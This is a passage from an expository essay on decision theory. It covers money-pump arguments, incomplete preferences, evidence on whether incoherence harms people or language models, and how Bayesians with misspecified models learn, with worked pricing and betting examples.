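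Most of these replies rely on his principle that whether a choice is rational depends only on what the agent can still bring about. McClennen's resolute agent rejects that principle. The pumps therefore give Clara a reason to change her preferences if she considers only what she can still bring about, but they are less likely to persuade someone who thinks her earlier plans should count.

### A piano and a boat

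Leo owns a piano, and a dealer offers him a small boat for it. Leo doesn't prefer either one, but he isn't indifferent between them. If he were, adding $100 to one of them would make him prefer it, but it doesn't. He has a *preferential gap*, so his preferences are incomplete.

*Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (2023) opens with the economist Robert Aumann's remark that completeness is "perhaps the most questionable" of the axioms. According to *Constructive Decision Theory* (2009), Savage discussed how hard it is to tell a gap in preferences from indifference. Defenders of the axiom often reply that people do eventually make choices. But if Leo picks the boat because he has to pick something, his choice does not show that he was indifferent.

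The dealer can try to exploit the gap in two steps. He first offers the boat for the piano, and Leo may accept, since he does not prefer the piano. The dealer then offers to swap back for $100. Leo has no preference between keeping the boat and paying $100 for the piano, so he may accept again and end up with his own piano and $100 less. But Leo can also refuse the second offer, and then the dealer has only exchanged a boat for a piano.

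Gustafsson therefore designed a longer pump to keep Leo from escaping it. The dealer makes up to four offers and stops as soon as Leo accepts one.

| Offer | What Leo has if he accepts | What he would do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The piano, less $100 | Accept |
| 2 | The piano, less $200 | Accept or refuse |
| 3 | The boat | Accept |
| 4 | The boat, less $100 | Accept or refuse |

If he refuses them all, he keeps the piano for free. The argument relies on a principle of precaution, under which Leo should not pass up an option if he might then end up with something worse and could not end up with anything he prefers. At offer 4 he might accept or refuse, so refusing the boat at offer 3 would leave him with either the boat less $100 or the piano, which he does not prefer to the boat. He would therefore accept offer 3. At offer 2 he might pay $200 or wait for the boat. Refusing offer 1 could therefore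 cost him $200 instead of $100 and could not get him anything he prefers, so he pays the $100.

Leo can escape both pumps by never choosing anything worse than an option he has already turned down. In the two-step trade, he has turned down keeping the piano for free, so he will not buy it back. In the longer pump, he will not pay $200 after refusing to pay $100, or take the boat minus $100 after refusing the boat, but he can safely refuse every offer.

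A resolute Clara has to act against her preferences, but Leo does not if he knows the offers in advance and his strict preferences are transitive. Suppose he passed up X and must now choose between Y and Z, where Y is worse than X. His policy rules out Y, which goes against his preferences only if he prefers Y to Z. But then Z is also worse than X, so he would have foreseen that passing up X could only leave him worse off, and he would have taken X.

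Gustafsson objects that by offer 4, the boat Leo turned down is a sunk cost. If Leo has no preference between the piano and the boat less $100, it is hard to see why taking the boat would be irrational. That seems right, but keeping the piano would not be irrational either. Leo needs some way to decide, and considering what he has already turned down is at least as good a way as flipping a coin.

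*Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* develops a formal rule of this kind and proves that an agent who follows it never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain, even under uncertainty. The rule adapts one from *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency* (Bradley 2015), which argues that rational preferences need only avoid circles that contain at least one strict preference, and need not be complete or fully transitive.

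### Is there a coherence theorem?

No theorem shows that every agent who does not maximize expected utility will choose dominated strategies, though people who model AI systems as expected-utility maximizers often cite "coherence theorems" for this claim. The representation theorems of von Neumann and Morgenstern and of Savage are not about dominated strategies, and the Dutch book theorems restrict an agent's credences, not her preferences. Money-pump arguments do concern preferences, but they rely on assumptions that one can reject, such as Gustafsson's claim that only what is still possible matters.

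The complete class theorem, which goes back to the statistician Abraham Wald, comes closest. Suppose a festival organizer must choose a venue. A tent is worth 10 to her if it rains and 0 if it stays dry, a meadow is worth the reverse, and a hall is worth 6 either way. Nothing dominates the hall, and it maximizes her expected utility if her credence in rain is anywhere from 0.4 to 0.6. If the hall were worth only 4, tossing a coin between the tent and the meadow would dominate it, because the toss is worth 5 on average whatever the weather, and no credence in rain would make the hall the best choice. The theorem says that in simple cases like this one, a strategy is undominated exactly when it maximizes expected utility for some credences that give every possibility a probability above zero.

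But the theorem assumes a utility for every outcome, and an agent with preferential gaps does not have a single set of utilities. Some critics answer that a money pump can justify requiring complete preferences. They argue that Leo, who has no preference between the piano and the boat, will not object if a dealer swaps them in whichever direction completes the pump. Yet having no preference does not oblige him to accept every swap, and his policy rules out the swaps that would harm him.

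John Wentworth and David Lorell's *Why Not Subagents?* gives a better reply, arguing that an agent with gaps in its preferences would do better by getting rid of them. In their example, John and David share a pizza and change the topping only if both prefer the new one.

| Topping | Value to David | Value to John |
|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 1 | 2 |
| Pepperoni | 2 | 3 |
| Anchovy | 3 | 1 |

John and David both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but as a pair they have no preference between anchovy and either of the others. Suppose they agree that John will sometimes allow a change from mushroom to anchovy, and David will sometimes allow a change from anchovy to pepperoni. If each change happens on ten evenings, they eat anchovy as often as before, but they have pepperoni instead of mushroom ten times. Each gains 20 points from one kind of change and loses 10 from the other. Wentworth and Lorell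 conclude that such a pair has an incentive to complete its preferences, but note that the agreement may fail if the two people expect different offers.

The example does show that refusing every swap across a gap can leave an agent worse off. *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* replies that agents need not refuse every such swap. They can compare whole plans and choose one that no other plan dominates, without filling in their gaps. Passing up a sure gain is also not always a fault. Gustafsson describes an endless series of offers that each add to an agent's winnings, but she ends up paying if she never stops. Wherever she stops, she could have had more by accepting one more offer, even if she obeys every axiom.

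Critics also suspect that following such a rule would gradually make Leo's preferences complete. *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* compares him to a mule that cannot rank hay and water. Once it sets off toward the hay, we can predict where it will end up, but it could just as well have gone to the water. A critic commenting on the paper objects that the agent has completed its preferences at the first step. This may fairly describe how Leo behaves after he picks a plan, but it does not show that he had complete preferences when he picked it, or that he would have lost anything by picking another. The difference could matter in practice, since the philosopher Elliott Thornley has proposed using preferential gaps to design AI systems that let people shut them down.

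Another argument for completeness involves no trades. According to Nau's *The Shape of Incomplete Preferences* (2006), dropping completeness from a standard set of axioms leaves an agent with a set of expected utilities instead of one. Suppose Leo has two ways of valuing things. One puts the piano at 10 and the boat at 0, and the other puts the piano at 0 and the boat at 10. Both put a painting at 6. He has no preference between the painting and the piano, or between the painting and the boat. But he prefers the painting to a coin toss between the piano and the boat, which is worth 5 by either measure. So he prefers the painting to the gamble, but not to either of the things he could win.

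The principle of Negative Dominance forbids this. *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* shows that any agent whose incomplete preferences are sufficiently rich and satisfy independence must violate the principle. *A Dominance Argument Against Incompleteness* (2024) uses it to argue against gaps in value, but acknowledges that one could reject the principle instead. Rejecting it seems reasonable in Leo's case, because the painting is a compromise, and he can want a compromise more than a gamble without wanting it more than either prize.

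### Avoiding dominated strategies is not enough

Even an agent who satisfies every axiom gets little guidance from them. In *Winning isn't enough*, Clifton and DiGiovanni (2024) argue against choosing norms of rationality by asking which ones "win". If winning means avoiding dominated strategies, they say, a very wide range of beliefs and decisions will pass. The festival organizer's decision to book the hall fits a credence in rain of 0.5, but it also fits 0.45, and she may have no precise credence at all. The complete class theorem shows at most that *some* credences would make sense of her choice. She need not hold those credences, and her evidence need not support them.

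We also can't simply keep whatever methods have worked before. Trusting your gut might work well for judging people and badly for picking stocks, so you need some idea of why it worked before you rely on it in a new case. Clifton and DiGiovanni think that such ideas eventually rest on principles we accept for reasons other than their success. One example is Occam's razor, the preference for simpler hypotheses. It has a good record, but so does the rule "use Occam's razor until today and then stop". If we reject that rule because it is needlessly complicated, we are using Occam's razor again.

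Clifton and DiGiovanni prefer to suspend judgment where these principles do not settle a question. They accept that this may leave someone who cares impartially about everyone, including people in the distant future, with no idea what to do.

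## Do inconsistent people and language models lose by it?

In their stories, Ruth and Clara lost money because a bookie and a dean exploited their inconsistency. Psychologists have recorded many ways real people violate the same axioms, but they have rarely checked whether the violations harm anyone. Arkes, Gigerenzer and Hertwig (2016) searched the research literature for evidence of such harm in *How Bad Is Incoherence?*. They found 107 articles on money pumps and intransitive preferences, but none described a real person being repeatedly exploited as Clara was.

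### A safe bet and a long shot

Researchers know much more about preference reversals, in which the bets people choose conflict with the prices they put on them. A classic experiment from 1971 used two gambles:

- The safe bet wins $4 with probability 35/36 and otherwise loses $1.
- The long shot wins $16 with probability 11/36 and otherwise loses $1.50.

Each bet is worth about $3.85 on average. Many people would rather play the safe bet, yet they put a higher price on the long shot. Suppose Dan is one of them, and he prices the long shot at $5 and the safe bet at $3. A trader sells him the long shot for $5, lets him exchange it for the safe bet, and then buys the safe bet from him for $3. Dan has lost $2 and has no bet left.

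Arkes and colleagues found 1,036 articles on preference reversals and the principle they violate, but only four tested whether the reversals cost people money. In those experiments, the researchers traded against inconsistent participants, much as the trader does with Dan. Cherry, Crocker and Shogren saw reversals in 33% of cases at first. The rate halved after three rounds of trading and fell below 5% after nine. In a later experiment by Cherry and Shogren, only 2 of 54 participants still reversed their preferences after three rounds. Chu and Chu counted 55 reversals in one group before any trading and one after three trades. In the remaining experiment, reversals stayed as common, but each cost 39% less on average.

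These results partly support the betting arguments. The participants' preferences did expose them to losses, and most of them became more consistent after losing money, but nobody kept paying indefinitely. It is less clear whether people become more consistent when no one trades against them. Reversals declined in several experimental auctions, but in one experiment with real money they were as common after six rounds as at the start. Someone who never meets a trader may therefore stay inconsistent for years, but she may also lose very little because no one is exploiting her inconsistency.

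There was even less evidence about other axioms. Hundreds of studies show that people choose differently depending on whether the same facts are described as gains or losses. The only sign of harm came from negotiation exercises in business schools, where the number of deals a student closed could affect her grade. Arkes and colleagues also asked about 1,000 researchers on a mailing list for cases in which incoherence had made people poorer, sicker or less accurate. They received ten suggestions and thought one deserved a closer look. In that study, people bet as if "A and B" were more likely than A alone, but the bets were hypothetical. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman had found something similar with real payoffs.

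Arkes and colleagues acknowledge that inconsistency may be harmful despite the lack of evidence. Researchers may have thought the harm too obvious to test, or may have looked for it, found none and not published the result. Nearly all of the 1,036 articles in the search were about something else, so the search mostly shows how seldom anyone has tested whether inconsistency is harmful.

### Coherence and correspondence

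Psychologists who doubt that coherence matters much usually prefer an external standard called *correspondence*. They measure it by how accurate, healthy or wealthy a person is, or ultimately by whether she survives.

Arkes and colleagues illustrate the difference between coherence and accuracy with beliefs about HIV. Someone who is 99% sure that HIV does not cause AIDS, and 1% sure that it does, is coherent. The South African government under Thabo Mbeki held a similar view and delayed antiretroviral treatment, which led to an estimated 330,000 deaths. Someone else might be 99.9% sure that HIV causes AIDS and also 1% sure that it does not. A bookie could make a Dutch book against her because her credences add up to 100.9%, but she would have started the treatment program.

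The example shows that being accurate can matter far more than being coherent. It does not show that incoherence is harmless in general, still less that it helps, since a third person with credences of 99.9% and 0.1% would do at least as well as the second. Arkes and colleagues therefore need further arguments, and they defend four claims in all:

- There is little evidence that incoherence is costly, or that people fail to learn when it is.
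- Strategies that suit a person's environment can violate coherence.
- Full coherence is often unattainable.
- In some environments coherence helps people achieve other goals, and it is valuable there for that reason.

One example of a sensible violation comes from the economist Amartya Sen. At a dinner party, a fruit basket reaches Mr. Polite with one apple left, and he takes nothing. If there had been two apples, he would have taken one. Adding a second apple therefore reverses his choice between an apple and nothing. This violates a standard consistency condition, under which adding an option should not change how someone ranks the others.

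A decision theorist can reply that taking the last apple is a different outcome from taking one of two, so Mr. Polite has consistent preferences after all. That seems right, but as Sen pointed out, it means we cannot tell whether his choices are consistent until we know what he cares about.

The same reply works for a more surprising case. Houston, McNamara and Steer modeled an animal trying to survive the winter. It burns one unit of energy per period, can store at most 40, and dies if it runs out. Patch A yields two units half the time and is safe. Patches B and C yield two units 55% and 75% of the time, but carry a tiny risk of meeting a predator. If the animal has between 15 and 38 units stored, its best policy is to choose B over A, C over B, and A over C. This makes sense if the two patches it is choosing between will remain available. An animal that can always go back to C can rebuild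 its reserves quickly, so it can stay safe for now. An animal with only A and B needs to stock up early. The animal's choices run in a circle, but each depends on which patches it can visit later, and unlike Clara, it would not pay to go around the circle.

Arkes and colleagues argue that coherence is unattainable by imagining someone who has 20 beliefs about each of 150 acquaintances. She would have to compare 4,498,500 pairs of beliefs to rule out conflicts between any two. They estimate that this would take more than six years at one pair per second for eight hours a day, but the correct figure is about 156 days. She would then have to check larger groups, because three beliefs can conflict even when each pair of them is compatible. No one could check all their beliefs this way, but a person might still gain by removing the conflicts they notice.

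They also argue that conflicting goals can make consistency impossible. Their example is a doctor in Virginia who explained the benefits and harms of the PSA test, a blood test for prostate cancer, to a patient who then declined it. The patient later died of the disease, and his family won a million dollars in court. After that, the doctor recommended the test to every man, although he did not think the evidence supported it. This is a weak argument against coherence in the technical sense, because the doctor is trading his patients' interests against the risk of a lawsuit, and an agent can do that without violating any axiom.

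The argument that coherence can be useful is more convincing. Males of the fish species *A. burtoni* watch their rivals fight. If one fish beats another, and the loser beats a third, the observer infers that the first would also beat the third. This helps him avoid fights he would lose. The inference is useful because these fish can be ranked by strength. It would mislead him if the third fish could beat the first.

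Arkes and colleagues know of only one experiment that looked for *benefits* of inconsistency. In it, more than 800 people were given 72 problems, and those who violated expected utility theory and consistency over time earned more on average than those who did not. This result is compatible with decision theory, which does not require anyone to maximize money. For example, a consistently impatient person will always take a smaller payment if it comes sooner.

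### Economists and a cancer test

To find out whether coherent people have more accurate beliefs, researchers have to measure coherence and accuracy in the same people. Berg, Biele and Gigerenzer (2016), in *Consistent Bayesians Are No More Accurate Than Non-Bayesians*, interviewed 133 men at the annual meeting of the American Economic Association, nearly all of them economists. The interviewer told each man that 5% of men in their fifties without symptoms have a positive PSA test, and that 2.5% have prostate cancer. The interviewer then asked him to estimate the probability that a man with a positive test has cancer and the probability that a man with cancer tests positive.

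By Bayes' theorem, the first answer must be half the second, because 2.5% is half of 5%. An economist could therefore be consistent without knowing anything about the test, for example by answering 10% and 20%, or 40% and 80%. Even so, 36 men said that a positive test meant a chance of cancer above 50%, which is impossible given the numbers they had just heard.

Berg and colleagues measured accuracy with separate questions about how many American men are diagnosed with prostate cancer in their lifetime and how many die of it. The published figures were 17.7% and 2.8%. Among the 125 men with usable answers, the correlation between inconsistency and inaccuracy was practically zero (−0.04). The 24 men whose answers satisfied Bayes' theorem exactly were typically wrong by a factor of about 3.5, and the rest by a factor of about 2.5, though the difference could be due to chance. The two least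 accurate men were perfectly consistent. Consistency also made no measurable difference to whether a man had taken the test himself.

With this sample, Berg and colleagues would probably have detected a correlation of one third but could easily have missed a weaker one. It is also unclear why we should expect any correlation. The consistency questions tested whether a man could work with two numbers he had just heard, while the accuracy questions tested whether he already knew two others. A good mathematician who has never read about prostate cancer would pass the first test and fail the second.

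### The wisdom of the coherent

Other studies have found a connection between coherence and accuracy. In *How generalizable is good judgment?*, Mellers, Baker and colleagues (2017) tested the coherence of superforecasters, people who scored in the top 2% of a large tournament for predicting world events. The superforecasters did as well as or better than less accurate forecasters and undergraduates.

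*The Wisdom of the Coherent* (Collins, Mandel and colleagues, 2023) questions the earlier studies that found no connection between coherence and accuracy. Those studies had few participants, and their measure of incoherence let errors in opposite directions cancel out. Someone whose probabilities added up to 1.2 on one question and 0.8 on another would have counted as coherent on average.

Collins and colleagues asked whether giving coherent people more influence over a group's estimate improves it. They reanalyzed two sets of data, one of which came from the experiments in *Probabilistic Coherence Weighting for Optimizing Expert Forecasts*, where 58 students judged sets of related statements on 60 topics. For instance, the students gave probabilities that Neil Armstrong was the first man on the moon, that Buzz Aldrin was, and that one or the other was. To be coherent, the third probability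 should equal the sum of the first two.

The researchers first replaced each student's probabilities with the nearest coherent ones, just as Ruth could improve her credences by moving to the nearest point on the line. They then averaged the students' answers, giving less weight to students whose original probabilities were further from coherent. This reduced the group's error by up to 21.4% compared with a simple average.

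In the other set of data, 2,858 people estimated probabilities about two fictional species of turtle from statistics about the turtles' genes. The same method reduced the error by up to 38.0%. Both figures are for the best combination of group size and weighting rule that the researchers tried, so they are better read as upper limits than as typical gains.

Collins and colleagues offer a different explanation for each result. People who had the statistics about the turtles could calculate the right answers by Bayes' theorem, so coherent reasoning led to accuracy. For the moon question, coherence was instead a sign of knowledge. Students could not work out who walked on the moon by reasoning coherently, but a student who knows that it was Armstrong will answer 1, 0 and 1, which happens to be coherent, while a student who is guessing may give incoherent answers.

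That explains why weighting by coherence worked better when the related statements were far apart in the questionnaire than when they came one after another. When the statements were side by side, anyone who understood the addition rule could give numbers that fit together. When at least one question about each of the other topics came in between, a student who was guessing could hardly remember what she had said, but one who knew the answer would give it again.

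Coherence is not always a reliable sign of accuracy. In the turtle experiments, four people answered 50% to everything, which made them perfectly coherent but quite inaccurate. In some large groups, they pulled the weighted average away from the truth. A student who was certain that Aldrin came first would also have received full weight.

The method also worked much less well when the researchers judged people by their coherence on *other* questions. For general knowledge, it then gave only small improvements when related statements were far apart, and almost none when they were together. That fits the result for the economists, whose consistency and accuracy Berg and colleagues measured with different questions. Coherence on a topic can show that someone knows about it, but it seems to show little about what else she knows.

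### Asking a machine the same thing many times

People get tired and remember their earlier answers, which limits how thoroughly anyone can test them. Researchers can ask a language model thousands of related questions in separate conversations, so it can't see its other answers. In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) asked fifteen models 365,100 questions in this way. They supplied 60 days of a stock's returns and asked how likely the next day's return was to fall in a certain range. They then calculated the largest profit that someone could guarantee by betting at the model's probabilities.

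In one case, a model gave a probability of 0.40 to a small fall, 0.38 to a small rise, and 0.82 to one or the other, although the first two add up to only 0.78. Ruth made the same mistake with her horses. The model's mistake guaranteed a bettor a profit of about 1.1 cents for every dollar staked.

The average guaranteed profit was 0.2 cents per dollar against the most coherent model, GPT-OSS-120B, and 20 cents against the least coherent, Mistral Small 3.2. More coherent models also tended to be more accurate. The rankings by coherence and by accuracy had a correlation of 0.91, where 1 would mean identical rankings, although the models' Brier penalties ranged only from 0.197 to 0.216. A more capable model could be better at both, so the correlation does not show that coherence made the models accurate. Some of the models may also have seen the actual stock prices in training.

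Irrelevant remarks could make the answers much less coherent. For example, the guaranteed profit against GPT-OSS-120B rose when the person asking added "I'm feeling really optimistic about this." The profit almost disappeared when the researchers asked all fourteen questions about a stock at once. In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) found a similar contrast with questions about politics, technology and other future events. When they asked related questions in separate chats, they could make a Dutch book more than half the time for almost every combination of model and axiom they tested. Within a single chat, they could do so in only 10% of cases for Gemini 2.5 Pro and in one case out of 30 for Gemma 4.

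It is unclear whether answers from separate chats should count as the beliefs of one agent. They are a little like the opinions of Christensen's married couple, who disagreed about the rain and together lost a dollar. A user who asks a single question loses nothing if the model would have contradicted its answer in another chat. But a company that acts on thousands of separate answers bears all the losses from their contradictions, so it has good reason to make the answers consistent.

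Filbry and colleagues also measured how much faulty updating hurts performance. A model had to work out which of eight fictional classes a protein belonged to by choosing experiments and revising its probabilities after each result. The researchers compared it with a program that used Bayes' theorem. When the models had to answer immediately, their final probability for the correct class was at least 30 percentage points lower than the program's. When they could reason first, the gap shrank considerably, and one version of Gemma 4 matched the program. In a harder version of the task that required simulations, Gemini 2.5 Pro matched the program once it could run code. As with the turtles, the models already had every probability they needed, so Bayes' theorem was bound to give the best answer. A real scientist would first have to come up with those probabilities.

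It is less clear that training a model to be consistent improves its forecasts. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *From Drift to Coherence*, had models answer the same multiple-choice question repeatedly with their earlier answers in view. A coherent forecaster should not expect her probabilities to drift merely because she repeats herself, but a small Llama model's probabilities drifted over roughly the first five answers before settling. Training against this drift reduced it, left accuracy intact, and brought the models' confidence closer to how often they were right. However, the questions had known answers, so the study did not test forecasting.

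There is some evidence that training a model to forecast accurately also makes it more consistent. Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, describes an experiment in which Chandak and colleagues trained a model on the outcomes of events it had forecast. Its forecasts became more consistent, although the training did not aim at consistency. Andrews also proposes penalizing models directly for any Dutch book against them, but only alongside other kinds of training, because a model can be consistent and still inaccurate. For example, a model that was certain every stock would rise by exactly 150% tomorrow would never incur the penalty.

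## A seller with the wrong model of demand: consistent learning that misses the truth

Ines watches a screen that shows 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on without end. She takes the digits for tosses of a coin, with 1 for heads, and starts out treating every possible bias as equally likely. If she conditionalizes, she will follow Laplace's rule of succession. After h heads in n tosses, her credence that the next toss will land heads is

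(h + 1) / (n + 2).

Before the first digit, Ines's credence in heads (a 1) is 1/2, and the screen shows 0. Her credence falls to 1/3, and the screen shows 1. It returns to 1/2 before the next 0 and drops to 2/5 before the next 1. The digits alternate, an easy pattern to spot, but Ines never gives the next digit a credence above 1/2, however long she watches.

Ines is coherent and updates without a mistake. Under her prior, the tosses are independent once the bias is fixed, so she counts the heads and ignores their order. If she had given a credence of one in a million to "the digits alternate", 20 digits would have raised it to about 0.8, and 30 digits to more than 0.999. Instead she gave it 0, and no weight to anything like it, so her prior is misspecified. An agent can sometimes give the exact truth a credence of 0 and still learn to predict well. If the digits came from a real coin that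 lands heads 70% of the time, Ines would start with a credence of 0 in a bias of exactly 0.7, but her predictions would approach 0.7 because she would give some weight to biases close to it.

The essay *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* treats 1/2 as a reasonable approximation to the alternating digits, the best that Ines's hypotheses allow. But it also describes a sequence she cannot approximate at all, in which each run is twice as long as the last: one head, two tails, four heads, eight tails, and so on. Her credence in heads swings between about 1/3 and 2/3 forever. It is highest at the end of a run of heads, just before a longer run of tails, and takes about a third of that run to fall back below 1/2.

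### Two prices and a missing demand curve

Ines's predictions did not affect what she saw on the screen, but a seller's beliefs affect what she sees because they determine the price she charges. Nyarko (1991) showed in *Learning in mis-specified models and the possibility of cycles* that a seller with a misspecified prior can switch back and forth between prices forever. Esponda and Pouzo (2014) work through a version with convenient numbers in *Berk-Nash Equilibrium*.

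Each week Marta charges either $2 or $10 for her product, which costs her nothing to make. She correctly believes that her sales are

a − b × price + noise,

where the noise averages 0 and has a variance of 1. In fact a is 42 and b is 4, so she sells 34 units on average at $2 and 2 units at $10. Her revenue is $68 at the lower price and $20 at the higher one, and she should always charge $2. But her prior covers only values of a from 33 to 40 and values of b from 3 to 3.5. Each week she updates by Bayes' rule and charges the price that she expects to earn more.

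| | After a long time at $2 | After a long time at $10 |
|---|---|---|
| Average sales | 34 | 2 |
| Values that fit | a = 40, b = 3 | a = 10b + 2, for example a = 35, b = 3.3 |
| Revenue she expects at $2 | $68 | $56.80 |
| Revenue she expects at $10 | $100 | $20 |
| Price she now prefers | $10 | $2 |

At $2, only one pair of values in her range predicts 34 sales, and if that pair is right, her customers hardly mind a higher price. At $10, many pairs predict 2 sales, but $2 is the better price under all of them. So she can't stay at either price for good. The longer she charges $2, the more she is tempted to raise the price, and when she does, sales are poor and she goes back to $2.

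Her beliefs can settle only if she charges $2 in 35 weeks out of 36 and $10 in the remaining one. The best fit is then a = 40 and b = 10/3, at which she expects to earn $66.67 a week from either price. She actually earns $68 a week at $2 and $20 at $10. But 35 weeks at $68 and one at $20 average exactly the $66.67 she expects, so she would never detect the mistake from her total takings.

In this example, the mistake costs her only about 2% of her revenue. Massari and Newton point out in *Rational beliefs when the truth is not an option* that if she kept the same beliefs and always charged $2, she would earn more and her beliefs would fit her sales better. A Bayesian cannot keep those beliefs while always charging $2, because an unbroken run of sales at that price would lower her estimate of b to 3 and make $10 look attractive again.

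### Where wrong beliefs settle

In 1966, the statistician Robert Berk worked out what happens to a Bayesian when none of her models is true and her actions do not affect the data. *Singular Equilibrium and Selection of Narratives* (2026) describes his result as a central theorem in economists' work on learning. Her credences concentrate on the models with the smallest Kullback-Leibler divergence from the truth. If P gives the true probabilities and Q gives a model's, the divergence is

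D(P, Q) = sum over outcomes of P(outcome) × log [P(outcome) / Q(outcome)].

A model's divergence from the true distribution is 0 if the model is exactly right and positive otherwise. Each observation multiplies the odds between two models by the ratio of the probabilities the two models assigned to it. Over a long series, the odds therefore grow exponentially in favor of the model with the smaller divergence.

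The best-fitting model is not always the most useful one. In an example from Massari and Newton, a coin lands heads 70% of the time, but a bettor considers only two possible probabilities of heads, 0.45 and 0.9. The first diverges less from the truth (about 0.127, versus 0.154 for the second), so he becomes almost certain that the probability is 0.45. If he wins $1 for each correct guess, he will always bet on tails and win 30 cents a toss on average. If he had come to believe the probability was 0.9, he would have bet on heads and won 70 cents a toss on average.

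He would also have been more accurate by the Brier score with the 0.9 model, since 0.9 is closer to 0.7 than 0.45 is. Bayes' rule in effect scores models by the logarithm of the probability they assigned to what happened. This penalizes the 0.9 model heavily for every tail, because it gave tails a probability of only 0.1. Both scores eventually favor a true model if there is one, but if all the models are false, the bettor's error can depend on which score is used.

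Esponda and Pouzo extended Berk's result to people like Marta, whose actions affect their data. In a Berk-Nash equilibrium, an agent's strategy is best given her beliefs, and her beliefs are the best fit to the data that this strategy produces. They proved that if behavior settles down, it settles on such an equilibrium. For example, an instructor praises good performances and criticizes bad ones, without realizing that unusual performances tend to be followed by more ordinary ones. Students improve after criticism and get worse after praise, although his remarks have no effect on them. He concludes that criticism works, so he becomes harsher than he should be.

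A wrong model can also be harmless. Suppose the tax rate on each extra dollar a worker earns rises with her income. If she assumes that tax is a fixed share of income, she will learn her average rate, which is lower than the rate on her last dollar, and she will work too much. If she instead assumes a fixed charge plus a constant rate on each dollar, she will learn the right rate for her last dollar and work exactly as much as she should.

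Berk-Nash equilibrium is too permissive because it allows actions that a learner can't settle on permanently. Fudenberg, Lanzani and Strack (2021), in *Limit Points of Endogenous Misspecified Learning*, show that a person can settle permanently on an action only if it is best under *every* belief about which of the best-fitting models is right. This is because beliefs keep moving between models that fit equally well. For example, suppose an observer of a fair coin thinks the probability of heads is either 0.25 or 0.75. Each head triples the odds on 0.75 and each tail divides them by three, so she will become nearly certain of each value in turn, infinitely often.

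People who experiment more do not necessarily escape. Dai, Chen and Qian (2026), in *Dynamic Decision-Making under Model Misspecification*, study Thompson sampling, a popular method in which an agent picks a model at random according to its credences and acts as if that model were true. They consider a firm with two wrong models of demand, one of which recommends a high price and the other a low one. Three things can happen:

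- Each price produces data that favor the model recommending it. The firm settles on one price forever, possibly the worse one, and luck determines which.
- One model fits better at both prices, and the firm comes to believe it.
- Each price produces data that count against the model recommending it. The firm's beliefs then fluctuate forever, as Marta's do.

The firm's losses keep growing in proportion to time in the last case, and also in the first case if it settles on the worse price. Dai and colleagues expect that the more models a firm has, the less likely it is to fluctuate endlessly among all of them. A firm with many wrong models should usually end up believing one or a few of them.

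### Losing without a certain loss

Marta has coherent credences and conditionalizes, so by Skyrms's theorem no bookie can guarantee a profit from her. But a rival who knows the real demand curve can still expect to profit. Suppose Marta has charged $2 for so long that she is sure a is 40 and b is 3. The rival offers her a contract that pays $1 for every unit she sells next week at $10. She expects to sell 10 units, so she would pay almost $10 for the contract and collect about $2. This isn't a Dutch book, because she could still make a profit by selling 11 units, though that is very unlikely.

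Catonini and Lanzani (2022) generalize the distinction in *A Dutch-book trap for misspecification*. They consider people who may be wrong about how likely each observation is under each hypothesis. Such a person is safe from a guaranteed loss if and only if she updates by Bayes' rule, even with the wrong probabilities. (The exception is when she still believes in something the evidence has made impossible.) But if her probabilities are wrong, someone may be able to offer her bets that lose money *on average*, whichever hypothesis is true.

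In their example, Larry wants to see fireworks that are at the square, the marina or the park. A separate bus goes to each place, and he takes whichever comes first, which is equally likely to be any of the three. If he ends up in the wrong place, he always thinks he probably just missed the right bus, so he gives a credence of 3/4 to the previous bus's destination and 1/4 to the remaining place. A bookie then offers him a bet that wins $9 if the fireworks are where the previous bus went and loses $10 if they are at the remaining place. He expects to gain $4.25. But wherever the fireworks are, he is equally likely to arrive there and not bet, to win $9, or to lose $10, so he loses 33 cents on average.

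One Larry might well win. A crowd of people who reason like him will almost surely lose money between them, and so will he if he does this every year. To avoid such losses, he must update a prior with the *correct* probabilities of taking each bus. That requirement concerns how buses run, so he cannot meet it by making his beliefs consistent. (The bookie needs to know the correct probabilities better than Larry does, though not perfectly.)

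### Certain of success

Many Bayesians would say that Marta's mistake was to rule out the true demand curve. Gilboa and colleagues' deluded graduate student made the same mistake when he ruled out the possibility that he was not gifted. Suppose he thinks that a gifted student fails 1% of exams if the professors are competent and 50% if they are not, and he starts out 5% confident that they are incompetent. One failure raises that to about 72%, and three raise it above 99.9%. If he had allowed a 1% chance that he was not gifted, in which case he would fail 90% of exams, three failures would have raised that chance to about 54%.

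Two classic theorems seem to imply that a more open-minded person would do better. In 1962, David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved that if someone gives positive credence to every event whose true probability is positive, her predictions will almost surely converge to the true probabilities. A prior meets this condition if it gives any positive credence to the true hypothesis. Nora and Tom met it, so they came to agree about their coin. Ines did not meet it, because she gave a credence of 0 to the digits alternating forever, which was certain to happen. The theorem also covers only predictions about what the agent will go on to observe, so a seller who never tries a price may stay wrong about demand at that price.

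Joseph Doob's 1949 theorem has weaker assumptions and a weaker conclusion. Under mild conditions, a Bayesian's own prior makes her certain that her credences will converge to the truth. Before she opens her shop, Marta is certain that she will learn the demand curve if she keeps trying both prices. As Esponda and Pouzo point out, the theorem doesn't guarantee what will actually happen if her prior excludes the truth.

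Even a prior that gives weight to everything near the truth can fail to converge on it. Persi Diaconis and David Freedman showed this in 1986 for someone who estimates a quantity from noisy measurements without knowing how the errors are distributed. Her prior can put weight near every distribution of errors, and yet for some true distributions her estimate swings between two wrong values forever. The result depends on how nearness is measured. Lorraine Schwartz had shown in 1965 that, for independent observations from a fixed source, it is enough to give positive weight to every neighborhood of the truth as measured by Kullback-Leibler divergence. Ordinary priors easily meet this condition in problems with finitely many possible outcomes, and the trouble arises in problems with infinitely many.

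A forecaster might settle for calibration, meaning that her credences match the frequencies. In *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982), Philip Dawid proved that a coherent forecaster who sees the results as they come in must be certain that she will be calibrated in the long run, both overall and on any subset of her forecasts picked out by a rule that uses only earlier results. Ines's forecasts approach 1/2, and half the digits are 1, so she is calibrated overall. She was also certain that she would be calibrated on the forecasts she makes right after a 0, but there her credence in a 1 is nearly 1/2, and a 1 always follows.

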